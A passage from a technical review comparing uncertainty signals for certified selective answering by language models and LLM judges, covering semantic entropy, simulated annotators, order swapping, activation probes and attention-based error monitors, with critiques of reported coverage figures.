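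Several reported numbers also conflict with one another:

- The paper describes 500 calibration examples for every dataset, but its set of programming problems has only 164 items in total. Certifying 2% with the exact bound at δ = 5% takes at least 149 accepted answers without a single error.
- The figure of 82.1% appears as the coverage on NQ-Open and also as an average across datasets, although the main results give that average as 77.0%.
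- The coverage of self-verification on NQ-Open is 72.5% in one table and 70.1% in another. On news summaries, it is 62.9% and 58.9%.

These discrepancies are larger than some of the differences between signals, such as the 0.9-point gap between semantic entropy (65.5% average coverage) and token entropy (64.6%). The paper therefore gives no usable evidence about which signal to choose, and its 77% isn't a certified result.

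### Where the studies agree on sampling and token likelihood

For free-text answers, the evidence that sampling ranks answers better than token probabilities comes mostly from AUROC. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA for a modified semantic entropy and 0.65 for token entropy. Kotte found a similar gap between self-consistency and token likelihood on NQ Open. The certified comparisons on TriviaQA don't establish whether sampling is better, because Gui and colleagues didn't test a token-likelihood signal and later comparisons mostly tested signals built from samples.

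| Guarantee | Study | Data | Signals compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, with probability 95% | Wang, Duan and colleagues | CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, five models | Entropy, degree measure, eccentricity, EigV | EigV retained most overall, but the scoring affects the size of its lead |
| False discovery rate, on average | Gui and colleagues | TriviaQA, two models | Sampling signals and self-verification | Degree measure and eccentricity with word overlap did best; self-verification and number of groups did worst |
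| Error among accepted answers, on average, with a gap in the proof | Wang, Aniri and colleagues | CommonsenseQA, seven models | Entropy from option probabilities or from 20 samples | At a 15% target, probabilities worked for seven models and samples for two |
| Same rule | Wang, Aniri and colleagues | TriviaQA, one model | Semantic entropy from 5 to 20 samples | At a 10% target, retention rose from 72.7% to 80.3% |
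| No valid certificate | Akter and colleagues | Eight datasets | Information lift and ten alternatives | 77.0% coverage reported at 2%, with no base accuracies |

Option probabilities work better than sampling on CommonsenseQA, but sampling could still work better on free text. When the whole answer is one option letter, differences in wording and length can't distort token likelihood, and the model's probabilities directly give the values that sampling would estimate with noise.

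Kotte's multiple-choice results seem to contradict this, because self-consistency ranked answers better than token likelihood on MMLU's humanities questions. This is possibly because the models wrote more than the option letter, so token likelihood was averaged over words that had little to do with the choice. An operator with access to option probabilities should use the probabilities at the option letter, and can then probably skip the sampling needed for self-consistency.

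For free text, ten samples and a graded measure of similarity look like the better choice. The evidence that they increase certified coverage is indirect, because none of these studies certified both sampling and token likelihood on the same free-text answers.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

A more accurate model doesn't always give more coverage at a strict target. In the CommonsenseQA experiment, Qwen2.5 14B answered 84% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 75%. At a 5% error target, the Llama model retained 41% of its correct answers, while no threshold worked for the Qwen model. Wang, Aniri and colleagues attribute such failures to wrong answers with very low uncertainty. The Qwen failure occurred with option probabilities, so confidently wrong answers are a problem for token signals too.

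Sampling adds the problem of ties among unanimous answers, and drawing more samples solves only part of it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the model always gives the right answer on 500 and always gives the same wrong answer on 30. On another 200, it gives its most common answer 80% of the time, and that answer is right for 60% of these questions. On the remaining 270, its samples never all agree. With ten samples, about 21 of the 200 inconsistent questions also produce unanimous answers, and the error rate among all unanimous answers is 7.0%. With fifty samples, those 200 questions almost never produce unanimous answers, and the error rate falls to 5.7%. More samples can't lower it further, so no signal based only on agreement can meet a 5% target.

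Karimi and colleagues call this problem the wrong-consensus trap and try to correct for it. Their method turns each sampled answer into an embedding and groups the embeddings by similarity, letting each sample belong partly to several groups. It computes the entropy of the group weights and scales it to between 0 and 1. It then raises this uncertainty score if the largest group is small, loosely packed or poorly represented by its most typical answer.

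In their example, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. The entropy score is 0.55, just under the cut-off of 0.58, so the system would release "Sydney". The adjustment multiplies the odds of uncertainty, 0.55 / 0.45, by about 1.33. The score rises to 0.62 and the system abstains.

The correction depends on the single dissenting sample, so it can catch a weak consensus on a wrong answer but not a unanimous one. If all ten samples say "Sydney" and form one group, the method sets the entropy score to zero. Multiplying odds of zero still gives zero, so the wrong answer gets the highest possible confidence.

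Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help either. Wang, Aniri and colleagues tested a system that passes a question to another model when the first is too uncertain. At a 15% error target, pairing Qwen2.5 3B with Llama 3.1 8B raised coverage to 81%, from 72.5% for Llama alone. At 5%, each of the three Qwen models paired with Llama released about 1,776 correct answers, the same number as Llama alone, because calibration had in effect excluded the Qwen model. The second model receives only the questions on which the first is uncertain, so it can't correct the first model's confident errors.

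## Certified experiments on language models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. The judge reads a request and two responses, then picks the response it considers better. Its verdict counts as correct if it matches human preference, so a certificate at a 15% target limits disagreement with people to 15% of the pairs the judge decides. The rest go to a human. The verdict is a single letter, A or B, and studies of judges use the term "predictive probability" for the likelihood the model assigns to that letter.

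The confidence signal partly detects pairs on which people disagree. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair for a sample from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users compare two chatbots. On average, 90% of annotators backed the majority choice on pairs the judge decided, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained.

Errors in the calibration labels can greatly reduce coverage. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels for Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Coverage at a 10% error target fell from 54.8% to 14.7%. Flipping the label on a correct verdict makes it count as an error, even among the most confident verdicts, so flipping 5% of the labels uses up about half of the 10% allowed.

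### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues designed a signal for this task, which they call simulated annotators:

1. Take a few pairs labelled by each of several human annotators. The main experiments use five annotators with five pairs each.
2. Ask the judge about the new pair once per annotator, with that annotator's pairs and choices in the prompt as examples. Read the probabilities of A and B each time.
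3. Average the probabilities. The response with the higher average wins, and that average is the confidence.

If five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, the judge picks A with confidence 0.74, the average. When each pair has only one human label, the prompts for the simulated annotators differ only in which examples they contain.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, on AlpacaEval (responses to general instructions) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts).

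| Signal | AlpacaEval | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.550 | 0.548 |
| Predictive probability | 0.642 | 0.731 |
| Simulated annotators with random labels | 0.705 | 0.734 |
| Simulated annotators with majority labels | 0.718 | 0.755 |
| Simulated annotators with individual labels | 0.723 | 0.755 |

On AlpacaEval, most of the gain over predictive probability remains when random labels replace the annotators' choices. The gain there seems to come mostly from averaging over several prompts with examples, whatever the examples' labels. On TL;DR, random labels give almost no gain, so the annotators' real choices matter.

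The method also changes the verdicts. With Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval, agreement with people rose from 61.8% to 68.4%. That increase alone raises the maximum possible coverage at a 15% error target from 73% to 80%.

Jung and colleagues tested semantic entropy only on Mistral 7B, with 20 chains of reasoning per pair. They describe it and similar methods as mostly on par with the simpler signals. On TL;DR its AUROC was 0.650, against 0.613 for predictive probability and 0.654 for simulated annotators. On AlpacaEval it was 0.572, well above predictive probability at 0.457 but below simulated annotators at 0.632. The method groups the reasoning by meaning, so two different arguments for the same verdict count as disagreement, which may lower its AUROC.

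Later results for simulated annotators are mixed. Jin and colleagues compared them with predictive probability on five open-weight judges. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, simulated annotators raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. On Chatbot Arena, the two signals had AUROCs within about 0.01 of each other for every judge.

Badshah and colleagues found simulated annotators worse than predictive probability in all six comparisons, but they counted the five annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities. The majority's share of five votes can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many verdicts tie. With these votes and the exact binomial test, coverage on MT-Bench at a 10% target was 17% to 23%, because in practice only unanimous verdicts could pass. Their own method reached 25% to 54%, but it changed both the signal and the test, so the gap doesn't isolate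 the effect of either change.

### What extra annotators add to coverage

Jung and colleagues measured certified coverage with a cascade of three judges. Every pair goes first to Mistral 7B, the pairs on which Mistral is too uncertain go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and the remaining pairs go to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs left undecided by earlier judges, with δ divided equally among the three. The overall error is a weighted average of the judges' errors, so it stays within the target if each judge's error does.

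The results below are for Chatbot Arena at a 15% error target, averaged over 1,000 random splits with 500 calibration pairs. A cost of 1 is the cost of asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. The success rate is the share of splits in which observed agreement on the test pairs reached 85%.

| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Success rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.655 |
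| 2 | 61.5% | 90.8% | 1.288 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 90.3% | 1.920 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 91.0% | 2.849 |

Going from one annotator to five adds 2.3 points of coverage and more than quadruples the cost. With one annotator, the signal is just the predictive probability from a prompt that contains examples. Most operators would do better to use one annotator and spend the savings on human labels for the withheld pairs.

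The coverage figures may be somewhat too high. At 63.2% coverage, about 316 of the 500 calibration pairs are accepted, and the exact test at δ = 0.1 then allows at most 38 disagreements, or 12%. Test agreement should therefore average about 88%, and higher once δ is split among three judges. The reported average is 85.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the test as described.

In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from repeated prompting, but under the weaker marginal target. They asked the same judge three times with different prompts and random seeds, then averaged the probabilities. At a 10% error target, coverage rose from 81.5% to 95.1% on emotional-support conversations, from 34.6% to 48.9% on social chat, and from 46.3% to 55.0% on short dialogues from English exams.

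Some of that gain comes from better verdicts. On social chat, the base error fell from 34.6% to 28.8%, which would raise the coverage of a useless signal from 29% to 35%. The single judge's coverage on this dataset was 34.6%, not far above the 29% that random abstention would give, and about 30% of the verdicts it released were wrong. These averages cover only five random splits.

### Asking in both orders

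Judges often favour a response because it comes first or because it comes second. Badshah and colleagues have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and average the two probabilities it gives each response. A response that gets 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second averages 0.7. Their confidence signal is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which ranks verdicts in the same order as the larger averaged probability does.

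This signal takes two short calls and no labelled examples. It had a higher AUROC than predictive probability for all four general-purpose judges on all three main benchmarks, though the gain ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. For a judge model trained specifically for comparisons, its AUROC was slightly lower on two of the three benchmarks.

The paper also gives coverage at a 10% target for both signals, but it sets their thresholds differently. For predictive probability, the threshold was the one that met the target on the calibration data. For the order-swapped signal, Badshah and colleagues used the rule of Wang, Aniri and colleagues, which allows one fewer error but whose proof has the gap described earlier. With Llama 3.1 70B, order swapping gave 54.3% coverage on MT-Bench, against 39.6% for predictive probability. On Chatbot Arena, the figures were 58.3% and 56.5%. Average test error was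 close to 10% in all four cases. Order swapping gave more coverage despite the stricter rule, so the increase probably comes from the signal itself, along with a gain of about one point in the judge's accuracy.

With five samples per pair, self-consistency had an AUROC at or below chance in five of six comparisons. Yet the majority vote was up to ten points more accurate than the order-swapped verdict. That gain is surprisingly large for so few samples, so the result needs replication.

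### A network trained to rank verdicts

Jin and colleagues replace the average over simulated annotators with a small neural network. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for one of the responses when prompted with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five annotators require 155 prompts per pair, while the average requires five.

The network has three hidden layers, with 64, 32 and 16 units, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. For each dataset, Jin and colleagues generated about 3,000 extra labelled examples and formed 5,000 of the right-and-wrong training pairs described earlier. Training also adjusts the margin, γ, to minimize the ranking loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the network's weights divided by γ. A wider margin lowers the penalty, but fewer pairs meet the margin.

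The learned signal had the highest AUROC for all five judges on all four datasets, 0.03 to 0.10 above simulated annotators. A version trained without the adaptive margin gained much less.

In the comparison, the network uses about 3,000 labels that the other signals don't use. If those labels went to calibration instead and the judge decided half the pairs, the margin the test requires at a 15% target would fall from about 2.9 percentage points to 1.1. Jin and colleagues didn't test that alternative.

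They did compare coverage in two cascades, again at a 15% target with δ = 0.1, 500 calibration pairs and 1,000 random splits. The Llama cascade runs from Llama 3 8B to Qwen2.5 72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and the Mistral cascade from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B to GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives coverage, then success rate, both in percent. "One annotator" means the prompt includes one randomly chosen annotator's preference.

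| Cascade and dataset | Predictive probability | One annotator | Simulated annotators | Learned, no adaptive margin | Learned, adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 37.6 / 86.9 | 33.2 / 92.0 | 34.1 / 90.8 | 34.6 / 93.4 | 38.4 / 94.8 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | 58.6 / 0.0 | 34.2 / 35.7 | 31.0 / 46.9 | 32.7 / 37.9 | 36.9 / 51.6 |
| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 56.2 / 87.1 | 49.5 / 89.6 | 51.8 / 90.2 | 52.4 / 90.8 | 56.4 / 92.7 |
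| Llama, TL;DR | 43.8 / 74.9 | 41.5 / 73.1 | 45.8 / 73.6 | 43.5 / 75.4 | 47.6 / 79.2 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval | 54.5 / 64.7 | 48.7 / 74.6 | 52.6 / 72.8 | 52.0 / 75.7 | 54.5 / 82.1 |
| Mistral, HH-RLHF | 72.3 / 0.0 | 45.4 / 29.8 | 42.5 / 37.0 | 41.3 / 33.4 | 47.2 / 42.8 |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 83.6 / 72.3 | 83.4 / 70.0 | 84.8 / 74.0 | 84.8 / 74.4 | 85.2 / 77.9 |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 55.4 / 59.6 | 52.9 / 54.7 | 58.9 / 59.0 | 57.3 / 60.5 | 58.9 / 64.3 |

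The learned signal has the highest success rate in every row, but only 7 of the 40 cells reach the promised 90%. All seven are in the Llama cascade, on AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena.

### Why success rates fall below 90%

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to signals for which disagreement doesn't fall steadily as confidence rises. They support this with a simulation in which noisier signals produced more local reversals, where disagreement rose with confidence, but they didn't test whether reversals make certificates fail. In theory, reversals shouldn't cause failures, because a scan that stops at the first failed threshold doesn't require disagreement to fall steadily. They could cause failures if the software instead took the loosest threshold that passed anywhere on the list, but the fault would then be in the procedure rather than the signal.

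Part of the shortfall arises because the success rate is scored on observed test agreement, so noise can make a valid certificate look like a failure. The same is true of the retention figures of Wang, Duan and colleagues. For one judge at δ = 0.1, with equal numbers of accepted pairs in the test and calibration sets, noise would lower the success rate to about 82%. Dividing δ among three judges leaves more margin for this noise, while a smaller test set increases it. Jin and colleagues don't give the size of their test sets.

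Runs that abstain on everything also seem to count as failures, even though abstaining on everything is correct when no threshold is safe. In the Chatbot Arena results of Jung and colleagues, whose evaluation Jin and colleagues follow, one baseline has 0.0% coverage and a 0.0% success rate. On HH-RLHF, simulated annotators in the Llama cascade had 31.0% coverage and a 46.9% success rate, which could mean that about half the runs certified nothing and most of the others met the target.

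Coverage and success rate together limit how much this can explain. No run can cover more than 100% of the pairs, so an average coverage of 58.6% means that at least 58.6% of runs answered something. Coverage minus success rate is therefore the smallest possible share of runs that answered and missed the target. Except for predictive probability on HH-RLHF, this minimum is at most 16%, which could occur with a valid certificate and a noisy test set. The actual share is probably higher in some rows. On Chatbot Arena, the Mistral cascade covers about 85% of pairs, so at most about 15% of its runs abstained on everything.

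For predictive probability on HH-RLHF, at least 58.6% of runs in the Llama cascade and 72.3% in the Mistral cascade gave at least one verdict, and all of those runs missed the target. A valid certificate lets the true error rate exceed the target in at most 10% of runs, and noise alone shouldn't make more than about half of runs miss, even with a tiny test set. The high coverage is also suspicious, because predictive probability has an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55 on this dataset, so the verdicts it selects are hardly better than average. Most runs should therefore succeed if the average error rate meets the target, and the scan should certify almost nothing if it doesn't.

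The certificate could still be valid if the coverage average leaves out runs that abstained on everything, though the paper describes its results as averages over all 1,000 runs. In that case, the 58.6% would come from a few lucky calibration sets, and true average coverage would be about 6% at most. Otherwise, some condition of the certificate must have failed.

The cascade could be at fault, because it uses the same calibration labels for every judge. The proof by Jung and colleagues treats the first judge's threshold as fixed, although it depends on those labels. This flaw is probably minor. The scan stops soon after the first judge's errors become too frequent, so it never uses the labels of most pairs that go to the next judge. The first judge makes unusually many errors on the few pairs whose labels it does use. The next judge will probably also make more errors on them, which makes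 the next judge's test stricter.

A mismatch between calibration and deployment could do far more damage. If the software calibrated each judge on all the pairs, later judges would face harder questions in use than in calibration. Cheng and colleagues tested a similar mistake by calibrating three judges separately and then letting them vote. The marginal error rate was 11.8% to 15.4% on their three datasets, above the 10% target.

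Calibrating on an easier population has an even larger effect. Badshah and colleagues set thresholds for a 10% error target on RewardBench, where their judges are most accurate, and applied them to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Between 15% and 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. A mismatch of that size could make every run miss its target, but the published results don't show whether there was such a mismatch on HH-RLHF.

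Predictive probability's coverage of 58.6% and 72.3% isn't certified, because those runs missed their target. The fairest comparison is between the two rows where most signals reached a 90% success rate. In those rows, the learned signal covered 38.4% of AlpacaEval and 56.4% of Chatbot Arena, 4.3 and 4.6 points more than simulated annotators. Predictive probability's coverage was within a point of the learned signal's on both datasets, but its success rates were about 87%. A slightly stricter threshold might raise them to 90% with a small loss of coverage. Predictive probability also needs only one prompt per judge, instead of 155.

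## Trained probes against entropy at strict error targets

The certified experiments all used signals computed from a model's outputs, such as token probabilities, repeated samples or answers to several prompts. Probes that read a model's activations have mostly been tested without a certificate. Researchers typically pick the loosest threshold whose observed error on held-out answers is within the target, then measure error on new answers or plot the risk–coverage curve. These results can show which signals rank few wrong answers near the top and so could give more coverage at a strict target, but not how much coverage would remain if the threshold had to pass a valid statistical test.

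### Entropy and probes on the same questions

Phillips and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from BioASQ (biomedical research) and 1,000 from MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the options removed). A language model graded the answers. For each model and dataset, the researchers used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing.

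The study compared answer likelihood, semantic entropy from ten samples, a semantic-entropy probe and a correctness probe. Both probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The study also combined the correctness probe with each of the other signals in a two-input logistic regression. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA. The last column is the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the correctness probe, which would be 1 if they ranked the questions identically.

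| Model | Answer likelihood | Semantic entropy | Semantic-entropy probe | Correctness probe | Correctness probe with semantic entropy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

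Semantic entropy beats the correctness probe for Llama and Ministral, loses to it for Qwen and ties with it for Gemma. With only 150 test questions, the standard errors are about 0.03 to 0.045, so Qwen's difference of 0.044 could be due to chance. Semantic entropy has the higher AUROC in eight of the 12 model-dataset pairs and the probe in three, but semantic entropy requires ten extra samples per question. The probe beats answer likelihood, which takes as little compute at run time, in 10 of the 12 pairs.

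### Wrong answers with zero entropy

Phillips and colleagues plotted semantic entropy against the probe's score for Qwen on TriviaQA. A large group of answers has an entropy of exactly zero, and many of them are confidently wrong. No threshold on semantic entropy can split this group, so selective risk can't fall below the group's error rate.

The probe's scores for the same answers vary widely, and wrong answers often get lower confidence. The probe reads only the prompt, so it can't detect mistakes in the answer. It has presumably learned which kinds of question Qwen tends to get wrong, including some that Qwen always gets wrong in the same way.

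Even a moderately accurate probe can help here. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 48 of those, or 12%, are wrong. Semantic entropy alone gives no coverage at a 5% target. To reach 5% within the group, a second signal has to release correct answers at about 2.6 times the rate of wrong ones. A probe that kept 70% of the correct answers and 27% of the wrong ones would release 246 correct and 13 wrong, which is 26% coverage.

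Ministral's risk–coverage curve on BioASQ never fell below 15% error at any useful coverage when confidence was measured by answer likelihood, semantic entropy or the semantic-entropy probe. With these signals, thresholds tuned to stricter error targets missed them by a wide margin. Adding the correctness probe lowered this error floor.

### Combining the probe with entropy

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the correctness probe generally improves on entropy alone. Their detailed results support this for the two signals that need only one run of the model, but not for semantic entropy. The table shows how many of the 12 model and dataset pairs had better results with the combination than with the signal alone. Excess area is the area between a signal's risk–coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking. Target gap is the average distance between the error target and the test error,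 over targets from 5% to 30%.

| Signal combined with the correctness probe | Better AUROC | Smaller excess area | Smaller target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Semantic-entropy probe | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 7 | 5 |

For Llama, the combination with semantic entropy was worse than semantic entropy alone on all three datasets by all three measures. For Qwen, the combination raised AUROC on all three datasets.

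The target gap is a poor guide to coverage because it counts an error rate below the target as a miss and does not measure how many questions are answered. It is also noisy. With 75 accepted answers in each sample and a true error near 15%, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 5 percentage points, about as large as the best gaps in the study. This may be why semantic entropy has a smaller gap than the combination for Qwen on TriviaQA (4.5 points against 7.7), even though the combination has half the excess area.

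The worst failure is Ministral on MedicalQA, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe only 0.569. The combination scored 0.628, and the target gap grew from 20 points to 53. A logistic regression could have given the weak probe no weight. It probably gave it too much because it learned its weights on the same 700 questions as the probe, where a classifier with thousands of inputs looks much better than it is. Phillips and colleagues mention this bias but call it mild. The usual remedy is to split the training questions into parts and score each part with a probe trained on the others, so that the combiner is trained on realistic scores.

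MedicalQA is also a hard test for any signal because the models got only 17% to 23% of the questions right. That left the probe with about 120 to 165 correct answers to learn from. For Gemma, the probe and every combination had the same target gap as a system that found no usable threshold at any target up to 30%. Even a perfect ranking could not have produced a certificate at 5%, because that takes at least 45 accepted answers without an error, and no model got more than about 35 of the 150 calibration questions right.

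The case for combining a probe with entropy is strongest when a model often gives the same wrong answer in every sample and the probe works well on its own, as with Qwen on TriviaQA. An operator can check both conditions on the training questions. Kotte's combination of output signals, trained on a few hundred labels, also certified almost nothing beyond what single signals certified.

### What the training labels cost

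Labels used to train a probe can't also calibrate the threshold. Phillips and colleagues use 700 questions for training and 150 for calibration. If 40% of the answers pass the threshold, the calibration set has 60 accepted answers, and a 10% target with δ = 0.1 allows 2 errors among them (3.3%). A ready-made signal needs no training labels, so all 850 questions could be used for calibration. At the same acceptance rate, that would give 340 accepted answers and allow 26 errors (7.6%). The probe has to improve the ranking enough to make up for its stricter error limit.

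A probe may not need 700 labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied the number of training examples for Qwen3 8B and found that probes reached a useful AUROC with about 128 to 256 examples and improved modestly with more. Simple linear probes did about as well as small neural networks when trained directly on activations. Probes trained on a language model's grades ranked answers better than probes trained on word overlap with the reference answer.

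A probe's weights, its layer and the penalty on large weights must all be fixed before calibration. Phillips and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation within the training questions, so the choice didn't depend on the calibration questions. Their biased combiner also used only training questions, so its bias would lower coverage but wouldn't invalidate a certificate.

### Coverage from a probe with plenty of labels

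In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) report coverage directly. They trained a linear probe on about 75,000 graded answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and used about 13,000 more to decide when to stop training. They then tested the probe on 10,705 others. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a given passage. The probe reads the activations after the model has written its answer, not just those from the prompt.

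They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to six other question-answering datasets. Each cell below gives coverage in percent at error targets of 10%, 5% and 3%. The text-only row gives the best of three classifiers that use only the text of the passage, question and answer.

| Signal | SQuAD and TruthfulQA | Six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 85.5 / 62.1 / 38.2 | 39.1 / 20.7 / 9.0 |
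| Token likelihood | 71.8 / 15.4 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 |
| Best text-only classifier | 75.2 / 22.7 / 4.6 | 5.5 / 0.4 / 0.4 |

At a 5% error target, the model can answer four times as many familiar questions using the probe as it can using token likelihood, although the probe's AUROC is only 0.08 higher, at 0.88. The base error is 19%, so a perfect signal would reach 85% coverage, and the probe reaches almost three-quarters of that. Alves and Vermeersch left out all sampling signals, including semantic entropy, because of the compute they require, so the table doesn't show whether the probe would beat a signal computed from ten samples.

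The text-only classifiers are a useful control. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of 22 error detectors, reports that on some benchmarks the wording of the prompt predicts which answers are wrong. A probe can then score well without detecting the model's uncertainty, and a classifier that sees only the text will score just as well. Here the text-only classifiers do much worse than the probe at strict targets, so the activations must carry information that these classifiers don't get from the text.

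These thresholds are not certified, but with so many answers, certifying them would lower coverage only a little. If half of the 10,705 answers were used for calibration, about 3,300 would pass the threshold, and a test at δ = 0.1 would require an observed error about half a point below 5%. Tightening the target from 5% to 3% lowers coverage by 24 points, so tightening it by half a point should lower coverage by about six. Certified coverage on familiar questions would then be around 55%, provided the scan started at a threshold with enough accepted answers to pass the test. This is an estimate for one small model on an easy kind of question, and confirming it would require running the test.

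### New subjects and new tasks

On the six new datasets, the probe keeps its lead but loses two-thirds of its coverage at a 5% error target. Part of the loss comes from the model, which gets 35% of these questions wrong instead of 19%. That lowers the highest possible coverage at this target from 85% to 68%, and means the probe has to release correct answers at 10 times the rate of wrong ones, up from 4.5 times. The rest of the loss comes from the probe ranking answers less accurately, with AUROC down from 0.88 to 0.83.

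Even the lower coverage depends on having labels for the new answers, because Alves and Vermeersch used those answers to choose the thresholds. When they kept the probe's original threshold of 0.5, the error among released answers rose from 5% to 12%. An operator who moves a probe to a new subject may not need to retrain it, but would still need to recalibrate it.

All six new datasets supply a passage with each question, as SQuAD does. Probes tend to perform worse when the new data differ more from their training data. Srey and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets covering short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Probes on raw activations were among the best on their own dataset, but lost much of that advantage on another dataset and even more on another type of task. Probes on compressed features, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, transferred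 better. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

Other results range from almost no loss to complete failure:

- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) moved a probe between school mathematics and olympiad problems. It beat every baseline in both directions.
- *ICR Probe* (2025) measured average falls in AUROC on new datasets of about 10% for a probe on activations and 12% for a semantic-entropy probe.
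- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common label. Probes for Gemma and Qwen lost all of theirs.
- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. AUROC was 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99.
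- *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of its detectors did better than chance on new data.

The spread may arise partly because datasets define errors differently. Two sets of mathematics problems share a definition, but in a dataset that checks claims against a supplied passage, a true claim counts as an error if the passage doesn't support it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several datasets at once raised AUROC on unseen science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points for three models.

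A trained probe can lose nearly all of its advantage over signals that need no labels when it is used on datasets it wasn't trained on. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, trained probes on up to 30,000 answers per dataset, using five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A probe on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.868 on its own dataset and 0.739 on others. (Another passage in the paper seems to imply a much larger drop for this probe.) An untrained score, based on the weights that each attention head places on earlier tokens as the model writes, reached 0.736. For each head, the score is one minus the sum of the squared weights, which is near zero when the head concentrates on one token and near one when it spreads over many. These values are averaged over heads and tokens, and a higher average means lower confidence.

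Sampling doesn't clearly outperform trained probes on unfamiliar material either. Srey and colleagues applied their already trained probes to single claims from long texts about people, places and films, and compared them with semantic entropy from five samples and other signals that need no training. The probes were among the best signals for Qwen, but the untrained signals were often as good or better for Gemma and Llama. In some subject areas, both kinds performed close to chance.

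### New models

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model. Another model may have a different number of activations, and even if the number is the same, a given position may represent something different. An operator who replaces the model therefore normally has to label new answers and train a new probe.

One way around this is to keep the original probe and model and run the new model's text through them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also detected invented content in other models' text, and that detection improved when the model processing the text was larger. This could make probes usable with commercial models that return only text, but it requires running a second model.

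*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that uses attention instead of activations. The monitor treats tokens as points in a network, linked by attention weights, and also uses each token's probability. Different models seem to develop attention heads with similar roles but in different places. By design, the monitor's result does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Removing this property lowered average AUROC from about 0.69 to 0.59.

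Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained their monitor on five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families in turn. The task was to find unsupported statements in summaries, answers based on passages, and descriptions of businesses. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.694, against 0.598 for token probability and 0.514 for a probe on activations, which learned almost nothing that transferred to the held-out model. On ten further models answering general questions from memory, the monitor scored 0.677 and token probability 0.538. The monitor adds less than 8% to the running time. Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't compare it with semantic entropy. Its AUROC was below 0.7 in both tests, much lower than probes reach on the model and data they were trained on.

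The monitor scores the text in groups of eight tokens as the model writes it, so the system can stop partway through an answer and release only the part before the suspected error. Coverage here is the average share of each answer released. For Llama 2 13B answering questions from passages, releasing 90% of the text cut the rate of unsupported content by more than 43%, and 73% of the answers were released in full. Certifying such a system would require counting errors differently than these experiments did, because tokens in the same answer aren't independent. Each calibration answer could count only once, for example as an error if the released part contains any unsupported statement.

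## Stated confidence and self-checking: when the model's own report helps

Asking a model about its own answer takes less work than training a probe. *I-CALM* certified thresholds on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, but coverage was low. None of the experiments below has a certificate. Most report only AUROC, or coverage at thresholds the researchers chose using the labels of the same answers, so certified coverage would be lower.

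### Self-checking on multiple-choice questions

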